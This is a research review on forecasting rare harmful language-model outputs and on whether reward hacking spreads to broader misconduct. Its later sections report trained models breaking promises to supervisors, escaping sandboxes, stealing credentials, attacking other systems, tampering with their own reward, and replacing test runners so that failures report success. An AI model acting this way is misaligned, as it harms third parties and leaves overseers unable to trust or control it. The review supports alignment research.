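Developers can sometimes estimate the frequency of a failure that they have never seen. A prompt that produces a harmless response this time may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for each of several hundred prompts, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to the worst prompt in a much larger set.

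The extrapolation uses a pattern from the statistics of extreme values. If *p* is the probability of failure on the riskiest prompt among *n*, then −log *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose *p* is one in a million for the riskiest prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. In natural logarithms, −log *p* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases in *n* would reduce it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should have a failure probability of about 1.7%.

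Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

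Most of these tests used the probability of one chosen harmful text, which a model can calculate without generating any output. This takes little compute but leaves out every other harmful response. The forecasts also depend on only the ten riskiest prompts in the sample and assume that later users will write similar prompts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful response to a given prompt. They use importance sampling, which draws outputs from a version of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. To build the unsafe version, they alter the original model's internal activations. The estimate from *k* outputs *x* is

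$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of an output under the original and unsafe models, and *h* is 1 if a judge considers the output harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so half the time. With 500 outputs, the original would have only a 5% chance of producing any harmful ones. The unsafe version would produce about 250, each with a weight of about 1/5,000, and the estimate would be 1/10,000. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

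They also gave five models 313 harmful requests, taking first one response to each and then 10,000, which showed how much a single test can miss.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one attempt | Requests with a harmful response, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

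Some of the increase could come from the judge wrongly flagging harmless responses. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses 63% of the time. Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, because it uses the same judge. Rewording a request, even innocently, could also change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so we can infer little about similar prompts from an estimate for one prompt.

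A developer could combine these methods to test how verification affects rare failures, by training one policy with a weak verifier and another with a strong one and comparing the estimated frequency of a failure in each. Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has. The frequency would be harder to estimate for long agent rollouts, because the importance weights multiply from token to token and could vary too much to be useful.

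### Whether rewarded hacks spread to other conduct

A missed hack does more damage if it teaches the policy a general strategy, such as doing whatever earns reward. The harm could then appear in tasks the developer never audited. Khalifa and colleagues saw a modest form of this when hacking learned on a number puzzle carried over to other programming tasks.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to measure the general tendency. When a grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the task. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, one describing a grader that rewards honesty and the other a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs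 about the grader must be influencing them.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
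| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about completion did not create this behaviour. The documents about honesty caused the change. Sensitivity to the grader also grew across 14 coding tests, while sensitivity to other authorities changed comparatively little. The same method produced average shifts of 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a copy that other researchers had trained to hack.

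The o3 results don't show that weak verification caused the change. A model that seeks reward can score just as well under a perfect verifier, so more training of any kind might have had the same effect. The comparison between the two versions of gpt-oss-120b is more relevant because one had learned to hack, but it learned through deliberate training in hacking rather than because of a smaller verification budget.

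In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) repeated the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and found no such effect. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, but it does show that RLVR doesn't automatically produce the tendency.

*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, gives stronger evidence that hacking can lead to harm. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were open to hacking. They consider this a plausible substitute for a real training run without serious efforts to prevent and detect hacks. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems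 to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no harmful way to earn a high reward. The team found no signs of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. Ordinary alignment tests therefore gave little warning of the problem. The comparison with the earlier version can't separate the effect of hacking from that of further reinforcement learning, but a run on repaired versions of the same 80 environments could.

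Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that hacking during training contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents made unauthorised attacks. Anthropic assessed such incidents itself, found no single root cause, and acknowledged that testing before release had not warned of misalignment this severe.

Yudelson and Ivanov report a milder result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a varied set of hackable coding environments, and both learned to hack. On tasks where every test was a command that had to finish without an error, gpt-oss-120b learned to replace the program that ran the commands with one that always reported success. Both models also hacked more often in some unfamiliar environments. But their scores on six evaluations for sabotage, deception and similar conduct stayed near zero, except on one that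 Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

Yudelson and Ivanov contrast this with an earlier Anthropic study, which found consistent misalignment after hacking, and with a replication by the UK AI Security Institute, which found it only in some models and runs. In both of those studies, the models first read invented documents about reward hacks. Such documents might teach a model to see hacking as part of a malicious character, whereas a model that discovers hacks itself may learn only a set of tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov's two models can still become misaligned, as they did after fine-tuning on harmful examples. They also acknowledge that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak or too short.

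Qi and colleagues found misconduct mainly where the model could detect a way to earn reward, as did Yudelson and Ivanov. Their results differ in how severe the misconduct was, which could depend on the model's ability, the environments or the amount of training.

Fine-tuning experiments give weaker evidence that reward hacking spreads. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless hacks also hacked in other contexts, which it calls "some evidence" for generalisation. In its tests of released models on tasks where hacking required causing serious harm and evading oversight, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini hacked more than half of the tasks, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 hacked fewer than 10%. The lower rates may be partly due to models recognising that they were being tested.

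A good test of verification's role would train the same model on weak and repaired versions of the same environment, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes this comparison. It trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, with the loopholes either open or closed, using four or five runs per condition. The main question was whether about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as acceptable would stop hacking from causing wider misalignment, and they did not.

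Weak tests don't always lead to reward hacking. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the gap between a weak and a strict verifier grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and none of the training runs produced a high rate of hacking. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests missed. A gap between two verifiers therefore doesn't show that a policy has learned to cheat. There is also less reason to expect honest mistakes than cheating to spread to other conduct.

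*Physics of RL* suggests why the results might depend on the range of training tasks. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, but reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, can be reinforced in every environment. With 100 environments, reward-seeking could receive 100 times as much reinforcement as the trick, which might make up for being 100 times rarer at the start. In the paper's mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate.

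Yudelson and Ivanov's varied environments did not produce a strong general drive to seek reward, which is evidence against a simple version of this idea, though nearly all their environments involved programming. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A developer could use it to test whether a harmful habit is spreading because the verifier rewards it directly or because it accompanies something else the verifier rewards.
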